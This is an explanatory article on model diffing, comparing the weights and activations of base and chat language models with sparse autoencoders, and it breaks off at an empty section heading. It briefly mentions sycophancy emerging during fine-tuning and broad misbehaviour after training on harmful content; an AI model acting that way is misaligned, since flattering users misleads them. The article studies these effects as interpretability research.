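# Comparing Base and Instruction-Tuned Model Weights When No Training Checkpoints Exist

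## What is being compared: base models, chat models and training checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Developers make a chatbot in two steps. They first train a network on trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests, which produces a chat model (also labeled "Instruct" or "IT"). Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers. Several companies publish the weights of both models, so anyone can download the two networks and compare them internally. Researchers call this model diffing, and it is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. For many model families, outsiders have only these two sets of weights because the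 developer doesn't release the checkpoints saved between the two.

### From base model to chat model

In the first step, pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an optimizer shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind reports training its smallest model on 2 trillion tokens and its largest on 13 trillion. All the training that turns a base model into a chat model is called post-training, and it usually uses three methods.

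Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model to predict the next token, using example conversations. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the usual setup, in which only the answer's tokens count towards the loss and the prompt serves as context.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. A common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities the model assigned before this stage.

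In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scorer grades them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a second network trained on human preferences or a program that checks whether the answer to a math problem is correct.

Developers combine these methods differently. Meta's team alternated SFT and DPO over several rounds. It also tried PPO, an RL algorithm, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better. The Gemma Team used SFT, then RL with a reward model about ten times the size of the model being trained, and finally averaged the weights of models from runs with different settings. Comparing base and chat models therefore shows the effects of different procedures for Llama and Gemma. Both procedures use a chat format, in which special tokens called template tokens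 mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end.

### Checkpoints and endpoint pairs

Training changes a model's weights through many small updates. θ0 denotes the weights of the base model, θ1 the weights after the first update of post-training, and so on up to θT, the weights of the chat model. SFT of the largest Llama 3 models took 8,500 to 9,000 updates, so T is at least in the thousands. A checkpoint is a saved copy of one of these sets of weights.

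Meta released Llama 3.1 at three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), each as a base model and an Instruct model. Gemma 2 also comes in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. For each size, the public gets an endpoint pair, θ0 and θT, with no checkpoints from between them. Some releases offer less. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no public base model.

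The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with training data, code and checkpoints for every stage, which its developers call the whole "model flow". For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, anyone can download the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO and the final model after RL, which gives four points on the training path instead of two. Pretraining checkpoints are also public. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses seven from the 32-billion-parameter model, from the untrained network at step 0, through step 1,000 (about 8.4 billion tokens), to step 656,000 at the end of the main pretraining stage. All seven come before θ0 in the notation used here.

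### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

People can't interpret a single weight on its own, so a list of the weights that changed would explain very little. Instead, researchers mostly run the same text through both models and compare their activations, the vectors each network computes on the way to its prediction.

The usual place to record them is the residual stream, a running vector that the network keeps for every token. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, consists of layers with two parts each. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts read the residual stream and add their output to it. Leaving aside normalization steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

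h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

so that the vector at any depth is the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. In Gemma 2's 2B model there are 26 layers, and the vector has 2,304 entries. A base model and its chat model normally share these dimensions, so their vectors at the same layer and token can be set side by side, or subtracted.

The entries themselves are hard to interpret. One entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. A widely held explanation has two parts. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a feature, meaning a concept or property that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

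h ≈ α1·φ1 + α2·φ2 + α3·φ3 + …

Here φ1 is the direction of the first feature and α1 is its strength on this token. The superposition hypothesis is that a model has far more features than its vectors have entries, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another and each entry contributes to many of them. Neither hypothesis is established. Barez and colleagues cite features that lie on curved surfaces rather than along a line, and they treat linearity as an approximation that works in some settings.

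If the approximation holds, the task is to recover the directions from recorded activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this with a small network in two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths z, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(E·h + a)

ĥ = D·z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix D is a direction, and a latent is one of these directions together with its strength in z. The SAE's dictionary is made up of these latents, and it has more of them than there are numbers in the vectors it describes. For example, a dictionary eight times the width of Gemma 2 2B's vectors would hold 18,432 latents.

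Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + … + zm)

The first is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from only a few active latents. It is the sum of the latents' strengths (the L1 penalty), used in place of the number of active latents because that number changes in whole steps and gives the optimizer no slope to follow. The columns of D are usually constrained to length 1, because otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double every column, which would lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser.

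The substitute has a side effect called shrinkage, which makes the SAE underestimate how strong a latent is. Suppose a single latent points exactly along an activation of length 5. The loss is then (5 − z)² + λz, and its minimum lies at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the SAE gives a strength of 4 instead of the true 5. Shrinkage takes a more harmful form when researchers train one dictionary on two models at once. Top-k SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each token. Batch Top-k SAEs apply the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

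Two scores describe the result. L0 is the number of active latents per token, usually as an average. The fraction of variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (sum of ‖h − mean‖²)

In a made-up example, a model's activations have two entries, and an SAE has three latents that point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

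| Token | Activation h | Active latents | Reconstruction ĥ | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | first, strength 4 | (4, 0) | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | second, strength 3 | (0, 3) | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | third, strength 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | first, strength 1; third, strength 5 | (4, 4) | 0 | 2 |

The mean activation is (3, 3). Five latents are active over four tokens, so L0 is 1.25. The errors sum to 2 and the distances from the mean sum to 26, so the variance explained is 1 − 2/26, or about 92%.

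Real SAEs reach similar percentages with many more latents. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained one on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that explained 91% of the variance. A second SAE, trained on the chat activation minus the base activation, explained 82%. When they cut the second SAE to 2,304 latents and kept k at 100, the figure fell to 76%.

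Reconstruction and sparsity scores mean little without each other, since an SAE with enough active latents can reconstruct almost anything. Even good scores on both do not guarantee that the latents are correct. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half their latents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each has found the model's own list of features. It is therefore best to distinguish "latent" from "feature", because a latent is what the SAE produces, and whether it matches a feature of the model has to be tested separately.

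### Where model diffing came from

Comparing networks is much older than SAEs. Earlier methods mostly measured the overall similarity of two networks' representations, without identifying which concepts differ. Model diffing aims to identify those concepts. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the problem, to the best of their knowledge, to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team, co-wrote the note, so this account is partly first-hand.

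*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) gave an early public description of model diffing, and Olah called the post "pretty accurate" in a comment beneath it. The post describes model diffing as a systematic way of finding what differs between models in terms of high-level concepts. It proposes using the method to follow how a model changes during training, so that an overseer could inspect the changes. This requires checkpoints. Comparing a released base model with a released chat model is a reduced version of the proposal, in which the overseer sees only the first and last models in the sequence.

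The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a million lines of code with reviewing the 50 that an update changed. Dumas and colleagues argue that the effects of fine-tuning should similarly be easier to understand than the full model, because fine-tuning typically uses far less compute than pretraining and makes more targeted changes. Lindsey and colleagues cite results in which fine-tuned models kept using mechanisms much like those of their base models, and they hope to find a small set of changes in a mostly unchanged structure. The comparison also matters for safety, because developers worry about behaviours that can emerge during fine-tuning, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

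The hope is reasonable, but the analogy with a software diff makes it look stronger than it is. A software diff is an exact comparison of lines that already exist. In a network, the SAE has to identify the units to compare, and it may do so poorly. Post-training can also be substantial. Ettinger and colleagues put the pretraining of Olmo 3 Think 32B at about 47 days and its post-training at about 9, though the 9 days include repeated runs to choose settings. Even a small amount of compute can change a model considerably, so the size of the change has to be measured.

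### What the endpoints leave open

Software has a second record that an endpoint pair lacks, the history of individual edits. Subtracting the two sets of weights gives only the sum of all updates:

θT − θ0 = (θ1 − θ0) + (θ2 − θ1) + … + (θT − θ(T−1))

Anyone with the two downloads can compute the left side. The right side has thousands of terms, and infinitely many other sequences of updates add up to the same total. Some claims still follow from θ0 and θT alone because they don't depend on the path between them. For example, if a direction is strongly active on certain prompts in the chat model and absent on the same prompts in the base model, that is true of the two networks regardless of how training turned one into the other. But the two sets of weights alone don't show that DPO put the direction there, that it appeared before some other change, or that a second run would produce it again.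 Naomi Saphra, whose argument Barez and colleagues take up, goes further, arguing that an analysis of only the final checkpoint risks misidentifying even the function of the structures it finds.

For Olmo 3, we can see how behaviour changed between the base and chat models, though not the mechanisms behind the change. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers to each prompt from the 7B models and measured how much the answers differed in meaning by the average distance between their sentence embeddings. They tested the base model and every stage of two chat models, Think and Instruct, on 15 tasks. The table gives the changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

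| Chat model | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The final Think and Instruct models have each lost about two thirds of the base model's diversity, so their histories look nearly the same from the endpoints alone. The stage checkpoints show that almost all of Think's loss happened during SFT, while a large part of Instruct's happened during DPO. The table's −38 for Instruct's SFT is relative to the base model, but that stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint. The stage therefore partly restored diversity, from 38% to 62% of the base level, even though the table shows a loss.

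## Whether a released pair is the start and end of one training run

The notation θ0 and θT treats a released pair as the first and last checkpoints of one training run. That reading rests on four premises:

- The chat model's training started from exactly the released base weights.
- The base model's training data contained no chat data.
- A single sequence of updates leads from the base weights to the chat weights.
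- Both models can take the same input, so that any difference in their activations comes from the weights.

Developers seldom document all four conditions, and Gemma 2 and Olmo 3 each fail to meet at least one. Researchers can still compare such pairs, but the difference they measure then includes something besides chat training or omits part of it.

### The released base as the starting point

A developer could publish one copy of a base model and start post-training from another, for example one with an extra 100 billion tokens of pretraining. The two downloads would have the same dimensions, and nothing would look wrong. If θ0′ stands for the weights that post-training really started from, then

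θT − θ0 = (θT − θ0′) + (θ0′ − θ0)

The second bracket is pretraining, but comparing the two models would count it as chat training. This is worth ruling out whenever a pair behaves oddly. For example, features learned from the first-generation Gemma 2B base model fail on its chat model.

Model names alone don't show whether a pair is the start and end of one training run. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B has a different version number from its base, Olmo 3 Base 32B, yet Ettinger and colleagues made it by continuing the RL run of Olmo 3 Think from 750 steps to 2,300. They stopped there because they ran out of compute, while scores were still rising. The extra steps raised the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, and lowered the score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval from 74.2 to 69.1. Either Think model can legitimately be paired with the same base, but the two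 comparisons would lead to different conclusions about what RL does.

Most developers publish less about the starting point. *Gemma 2* mentions only that the team fine-tuned its pretrained models. The weights themselves offer a partial check. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, compared the output layers of two pairs without running any of the models. The output layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a candidate next token by multiplying its row with the final residual stream vector. Singular value decomposition factors the matrix as

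W = U·S·Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the residual stream, all at right angles to one another. S holds one singular value per direction, which measures how strongly W responds to it. The matching column of U shows how much each token's score rises when the vector points that way. Miyashita took the 30 strongest directions and the 20 tokens that gain most from each, then calculated the average cosine similarity between the rows of those 20 tokens.

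The base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B had the same token groups, and their similarity scores differed by less than 0.003 for all 30 directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several groups changed. Some directions that favoured brackets and punctuation in the base model favoured Turkish, Korean and English words in the chat model, and the similarity score of the second-strongest direction fell from 0.33 to 0.23.

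The Gemma result makes it very unlikely that the two models had separate pretraining runs. It can't confirm the exact starting point, since a copy from slightly earlier in pretraining would probably look much the same. The result covers the input embeddings as well as the output layer, because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them. However, the comparison summarizes that matrix's 256,000 rows with only 30 directions. The few rows for template tokens, which are among the most important for a study of chat training, could change completely without disturbing the summary.

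The Qwen result is weaker evidence of a large change than it appears, because singular directions are unstable when their singular values are close together. For example, a 2×2 matrix with 1.01 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the two axes as its singular directions. Replacing both zeros with 0.01 turns those directions by about 32 degrees, but by only about half a degree if the diagonal entries are 2 and 1. Qwen's second to twentieth singular values run from 22.88 down to 14.31, an average gap of less than 0.5, so a modest change to W could reshuffle many token groups. Subtracting one matrix from the other and measuring the size of the difference would be a more direct test. Miyashita also attributes the change to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but comparing only the two endpoints can't separate the effect of that stage from the effect of SFT.

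Even an exact subtraction of all the weights would reveal little about what the change does. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B on the same 100,000 math problems. Other developers had made Dream from Qwen by training it to fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The two weight changes had similar effects even though they were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.009. Two random vectors with 7 billion entries would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so the overlap is small but real. When added to Dream, both changes shifted its final-layer activations in related directions, far more so than random changes of the same size. The change learned on Qwen also gave Dream much of the improvement it got from its own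 fine-tuning.

The same experiments suggest that a small mismatch in the starting point probably wouldn't ruin a comparison of behaviour. Qin and colleagues subtracted the released Qwen2.5-7B base from its Instruct version and added a scaled copy of the difference to Dream's base model. The score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 19.4 points, even though Dream had moved far from Qwen. A small mismatch could still lead researchers to list a pretraining feature as a chat feature.

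Some chat models have no public base. Miyashita also analysed GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but couldn't include it in the base–chat comparison because OpenAI released only the chat version. Qwen 3 32B also has no public base. A base model from an earlier generation is a poor substitute, since the second bracket above would then contain a whole pretraining run.

### Chat data in the base model's training

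A base model's training text may include conversations. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the Olmo 3 base models go through "midtraining", a stage of 100 billion tokens of selected data. About 6.1% of this stage is instruction data, and about 8.3% is written-out reasoning, or thinking traces. Ettinger and colleagues included both to prepare the model for post-training. A final stage, which lets the model handle longer text, draws about two thirds of its tokens from the same mixture.

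The roughly 14 billion tokens of instructions and traces in midtraining are only about 0.25% of the tokens the base model trained on, but they come near the end of its training and overlap with the post-training data. The instruction data includes the SFT set of Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project whose prompts also went into Olmo 3's post-training. Some of the traces come from QwQ, the Alibaba reasoning model that wrote many of the answers in Think's SFT data.

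The developers ran midtraining with and without these two kinds of data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including the data raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 and the math score from 43.1 to 48.7, before any post-training.

For Qwen2.5 the evidence is indirect. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the base versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the chat versions. They found that the Qwen SAEs lost much less accuracy than the others, and attribute this to substantial conversation data in Qwen's base training. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A chat model could also stay close to its base because its post-training was light. However, in Miyashita's comparison, Qwen's output layer changed and Gemma's didn't. The two studies used different sizes of Qwen and looked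 at different parts of the network, so both can be right, but it is too simple to say that Qwen's base is already close to its chat model.

Chat data in the base model's training makes a comparison understate how much chat data has shaped the model. If the base model learned to recognize a question from chat data in midtraining, both models have the feature, and it will look like something learned from ordinary text. Earlier chat data can't make a feature appear to be missing from the base, so this problem doesn't undermine a finding that something exists only in the chat model. A finding that a feature "was already there" needs to be checked against the base model's data.

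RL research has run into a similar problem. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which the base model's training data contained the test problems, and meaningless rewards then improved scores as much as correct ones. With Olmo 3, researchers can address the problem by comparing the chat model with a checkpoint from before midtraining. That comparison also includes the effect of the math, code and web data in midtraining, so it works best alongside the usual base-to-chat comparison. Researchers using Gemma, Llama or Qwen pairs don't have this option.

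### Averages, distillation and hidden stages

Developers often train several versions of a model and average their weights:

θavg = w·θA + (1 − w)·θB

Here θA and θB are the results of two runs and w is a number between 0 and 1. Imagine a model with only two weights, both 0 in the base. Run A ends at (4, 0) and run B ends at (0, 4). Their equal average is (2, 2), which neither run passed through. A researcher can describe the difference between the average and the base, but there is no sequence of updates to reconstruct. If a mechanism formed only in run A, the average contains the weight changes that produced it at half size, mixed with changes from run B, and the mechanism may or may not still work.

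The Gemma 2 chat models are averages of this kind. *Gemma 2* reports that the team combined runs with different settings and also averaged "the models obtained after each phase". This could mean averaging several SFT models, or averaging an SFT model with an RL model. In the second case, the released weights would partly reverse what RL did.

The Olmo 3 team averaged models at several points. The 32B base model averages two midtraining runs that differed in their random seed, and then three late checkpoints of the long-text stage. This does not affect a comparison with the chat model, since post-training started from the averaged weights, which are θ0. But the final Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates, so training does not run unbroken from the base model to the chat model.

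An averaged model can also behave differently from every model that went into it. The two 32B midtraining runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on a group of math benchmarks, while the average of their weights scored 69.7. Qin and colleagues also mixed two fine-tuned versions of Dream, one with the weight change from Qwen and one with Dream's own, and found that some mixtures beat both. The best mixture solved nearly all the problems that both versions could solve and many that only one could. A correct analysis of such a model may describe a combination of mechanisms that no training run produced.

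Meta's Llama 3 recipe alternates SFT and DPO over several rounds. The rounds form one continuous training run only if each starts from the weights that the previous round produced. If each round instead starts from the base model and takes only new training data from the previous round, the final weights come from the last round's training alone.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", leaves the path intact but changes what the path can tell us. At each position in the text, the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 base models minimized

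loss = −(PT(x1)·log PS(x1) + PT(x2)·log PS(x2) + …)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, PT is the teacher's probability for a token and PS is the smaller model's. Ordinary pretraining is the special case in which PT is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. With a teacher, the smaller model learns a full set of probabilities at every position, including the teacher's habits. The Gemma team describes the pretraining teacher only as a large language model. If that teacher had itself gone through chat training, some chat behaviour could have reached the base models through plain web pages, without a single conversation in the data.

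Gemma 2 also used a teacher model in post-training. A larger model wrote most of the answers in the SFT data, and the smaller models also learned to match its probabilities on text they had generated themselves. If a Gemma chat model has a feature that its base model lacks, comparing the two can't show whether the feature came from human preferences or from imitating the larger model. Comparing sizes helps a little. The 27B model was pretrained without distillation, so a result that holds for all three sizes can't depend on a distilled base.

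The most surprising break in a path is Olmo 3 Instruct's detour through Think's SFT checkpoint. The Instruct model answers directly, without writing out its reasoning, so anyone comparing it with the base would assume that training led straight from one to the other. Karouzos and colleagues describe the actual route:

base → Think SFT → Instruct SFT → Instruct DPO → Instruct RL

The model first trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then trained on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. So Instruct is a retrained reasoning model, and the path from base to Instruct also includes the averaged Think SFT weights. If a comparison of base and Instruct revealed features for checking or revising an argument, a researcher who knew only about those two models would attribute the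 features to the second dataset, which contains no reasoning traces.

The Allen Institute also released RL-Zero models, made by applying RL directly to the base model, so the base and an RL-Zero model come much closer to being the start and end of one training run. These models kept 93% of the base model's output diversity on average, while Think and Instruct each lost about two thirds. All three types started from the same 7B base, so a finding from one pair describes the effect of that pair's training route, not of post-training on Olmo 3 in general.

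### Giving both models the same input

Chat models use template tokens around each turn of a conversation, and a base model may never have trained on them. The base model can still process these tokens because every token in the vocabulary has a vector, but if a token never occurred in the training text, the layers can't have learned what it signals. In a model like Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for reading and scoring tokens, pretraining still changes an absent token's vector. Each update adjusts the vector to make the token less likely to be predicted next, which is unrelated to marking a turn.

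The Olmo 3 developers left template tokens out of base training after testing the alternative. They formatted the Tülu 3 instruction data in different ways and used it in short midtraining runs. The table gives the scores on GSM8K (school math problems) and CruxEval (predicting what a program does).

| Format of the instruction data | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 49.43 | 32.89 |
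| Chat template in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Chat template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

Models trained with the special tokens kept producing them in their answers, so the program that extracts answers for grading mostly failed. Ettinger and colleagues attributed this to the tokens' absence from pretraining, because a template written in ordinary text did little damage. They chose plain line breaks between messages instead. In an Olmo 3 pair, the base model was therefore deliberately not trained on the template tokens.

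If a researcher runs a chat-formatted prompt through both models, the difference at a template token comes from both what the chat model learned in chat training and how the base model reacts to unfamiliar input. A latent that is active there only in the chat model might reflect either. This is a serious problem because researchers run some of their causal tests on these tokens. Researchers commonly choose the input in one of three ways, and each has a drawback.

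| Input | Held fixed | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same plain text for both models | Every token | The chat model may not act as a chat model |
| Same chat template for both models | Every token | The base model may never have trained on the template tokens |
| Each model's usual format | The question asked | The activations come from different tokens |

To compare activations in general, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical web text. The two activation vectors pointed in nearly the same direction at most positions, with cosine similarity below 0.9 for only 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. This comparison is controlled, but web text rarely calls for a chat model to refuse or to follow an instruction, so it probably underestimates the difference in actual use.

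For refusals, they gave each model its own format. The chat model received the full template, and they recorded its activations at the last template token before the answer. The base model received the instruction followed by a line break, and they recorded its activations at the line break. Both positions are comparable in function because they come just before the answer, but the tokens differ, so part of any difference in activations may come from the format. The Olmo 3 experiment suggests a compromise, which is to give both models a template in ordinary words, such as "User:" and "Assistant:". Both models then receive the same tokens, and the base model has trained on all of them, but the chat model works outside its normal format.

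Prompt format can affect a model's scores even when its weights stay the same. The Gemma team tested its models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with 12 combinations of prompt format and scoring method. The 2B model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A difference of that size between the base and chat models could come from the prompt alone.

Karouzos and colleagues controlled for this by changing the format and keeping the weights fixed. To test whether Think's answers are so alike because the model writes out its reasoning first or because of what it learned, they inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each answer, which forced the model to answer directly. Accuracy fell by 8% on a test of following instructions and by 32% on geometry problems, but the answers stayed about as similar as before. In story writing, the diversity score recovered by 0.046,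 a small part of the 0.34 that Think had lost relative to the base model. Most of the loss therefore comes from the weights. They also sampled every model at a temperature (a setting that controls randomness) of 0.6, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. This probably made the base model's answers more alike than usual, so the true gap may be larger than they measured.

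## Reading the chat model with features learned from the base model

One direct way to look for changes is SAE transfer, which means training an SAE on the base model and applying it, unaltered, to the chat model. The SAE should reconstruct the chat model's activations about as well as the base model's if chat training left the base model's features in place, and less well if the chat model represents concepts along directions that the base model lacks.

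Transfer also matters in practice, because SAEs take a lot of compute to train and many research groups have one only for the base model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied how training on harmful content can make a model misbehave more broadly. It used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the base model of GPT-4o, to read chat conversations in post-trained versions.

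### Scoring a reconstruction

One score is the variance explained, calculated on the other model's activations. The second score measures how much the reconstruction errors damage the model's predictions. Researchers run the model on a text, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers finish. The prediction loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score is then

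loss added = loss with the reconstruction − loss with the original activation

If an SAE adds 0.1, the probability of the correct token falls by about 10% on (geometric) average.

Some papers instead report the "loss recovered", which compares this damage with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss added by the SAE) / (loss added by zeros)

Using zeros as the baseline inflates the percentage of loss recovered. Replacing the activations at a middle layer of Mistral-7B with zeros raises its loss from 1.51 to 10.37. An SAE that adds 0.28 to the original loss therefore "recovers" 97% of the loss, even though it cuts the probability of the correct token by about a quarter.

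Variance explained and loss added often lead to different conclusions about how well the base model's features transfer to the chat model. Variance explained depends on the size of every error, whatever its effect, while loss added depends only on errors that change the next prediction on the chosen text.

### The first results: Mistral, Qwen and Gemma

In 2024, a small team of interpretability researchers trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model for three pairs: Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B, often called Gemma v1 2B. All the SAEs read the residual stream at a middle layer and learned from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and code. The team then tried each SAE on both models. The Mistral results were:

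| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active latents per token | Loss added | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |

On the chat model, the base SAE did almost as little damage to predictions as the chat model's own SAE. But it explained 8 percentage points less of the variance and used 25 more latents per token.

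Transfer from chat to base was clearly weaker. However, the chat SAE activated only 72 latents per token on the base model, and fewer active latents make a reconstruction worse even if the chat model lost none of the base model's features. A fair test for lost features would hold the number of active latents fixed.

The same team also had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions and tested the SAEs on the answers. The model predicts its own answers very well, with a loss of 0.16. The chat model's SAE raised the loss by 0.30 and the base model's SAE by 0.33. The gap between the SAEs is again small, but both make the predictions much worse. The typical probability of the correct token falls from 85% to 63% with the chat SAE and to 61% with the base SAE. An SAE can therefore "transfer", in the sense of working about as well as one trained on the chat model, even if neither works very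 well.

In Qwen1.5-0.5B, the base SAE added less to the chat model's loss than the chat model's own SAE did (0.24 against 0.43), even though it explained less of the variance (59% against 76%). This may be because chat training had made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss on the Pile from 2.29 to 2.99. The base SAE may pull activations back towards those of the base model, undoing some of that harm. On users' prompts, inserting the base SAE lowered the chat model's loss from 4.20 to 3.69.

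In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) also found that some base SAEs lowered the loss on Gemma 2 9B. They note that post-training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, so its loss on prompts has room to improve. In such cases, a small increase in loss is poor evidence that the SAE has captured the chat model's activations.

With Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed in both directions. The base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Its explained variance was −1,499%, meaning its squared error was 16 times that of always predicting the average activation. The chat SAE activated 6,928 latents per token and raised the base model's loss to 98.3, compared with 12.45 when the activation is deleted altogether.

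The team attributed the failure to Gemma v1's base and chat weights differing far more than those of other pairs. Unusually heavy chat training could explain the difference, as could starting that training from a model other than the released base.

A follow-up project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, suggests that a base model's SAE transfers poorly when the two models' activations have low cosine similarity. It compared Gemma v1 2B with a version of its chat model fine-tuned on Python code, and Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on math. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 for the Gemma pair and 0.96 for the Mistral pair. The loss added by the base SAE rose from 0.51 on the base model to 4.21 on the fine-tune for Gemma, but only from 0.15 to 0.16 for Mistral. Two pairs don't establish a rule, but anyone can compute these similarities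 before training an SAE.

### The activations left out of the count

The Mistral table excludes the longest activation vectors, which make up less than 1% of the total. In Mistral's chat model, about half of these vectors occur at the beginning-of-text marker and nearly all the rest at newlines. Including them reduced the variance that the base SAE explained on the chat model from 61% to 32% and increased its average squared error more than 500-fold. The added loss rose only from 0.10 to 0.14.

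Leaving out a few extreme vectors is reasonable for a general comparison, because their squared errors outweigh all the others. It is riskier for research on chat behaviour, because a chat template can end in a newline, as Gemma's does, right before the model begins its answer.

Further training fixed most of the problem. The team continued training Mistral's base SAE on the chat model's activations, using 5 million tokens of text from the Pile. With the extreme vectors included, the SAE then explained 65% of the variance and added 0.11 to the loss. An SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens explained 69% and added 0.08, so the further training came close with less than 1% as much data. The team did not check whether the latents were still as easy to interpret after the further training.

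### Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and the last layer

The transfer failure seen in Gemma v1 did not recur in Gemma 2. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that, on the same kind of web text, a base SAE added 0.863 to the loss of Gemma 2 2B's base model and 0.886 to that of its chat model. The SAE therefore worked almost as well on the chat model as on the base model, although in both the added loss cuts the probability of the correct token by more than half.

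Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on 1,024 answers that the chat model had written. SAEs trained on the base model added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the chat model, but the gap in variance explained was larger. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features are active and also adds some chat-specific features, which account for variance but have little effect on the next token.

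They did not test this hypothesis, but the way they trained the chat SAEs gives it some support. They trained both sets of SAEs on the same pretraining documents, wrapped in Gemma's chat template for the chat model. Exposure to real conversations therefore can't explain the gap, which must come from the chat model's weights or from the template.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of the Llama 3.1 8B base model and applied them to the Instruct model on 4,000 real chat histories. The SAEs' performance did not deteriorate significantly, except at the final layer. At layer 15, one SAE added 0.162 to the base model's loss and only 0.090 to the Instruct model's. They warn against reading this as a better fit, because predictions on chat text are less sensitive to the SAE's errors.

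Their exception may be part of a pattern. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and chat SAEs on Dream-7B, the model built from Qwen that fills in masked text. The two kinds were nearly interchangeable at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but not at layer 27, the deepest. This is plausible because the last layer's output leads almost directly to the token probabilities, so a chat model that produces different text from the base model has to differ there. Most of the favourable results come from the middle of the network. For example, Lieberum and colleagues used layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42 for their chat SAEs, and the 2024 tests used a single middle layer.

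### Separating new text from new weights

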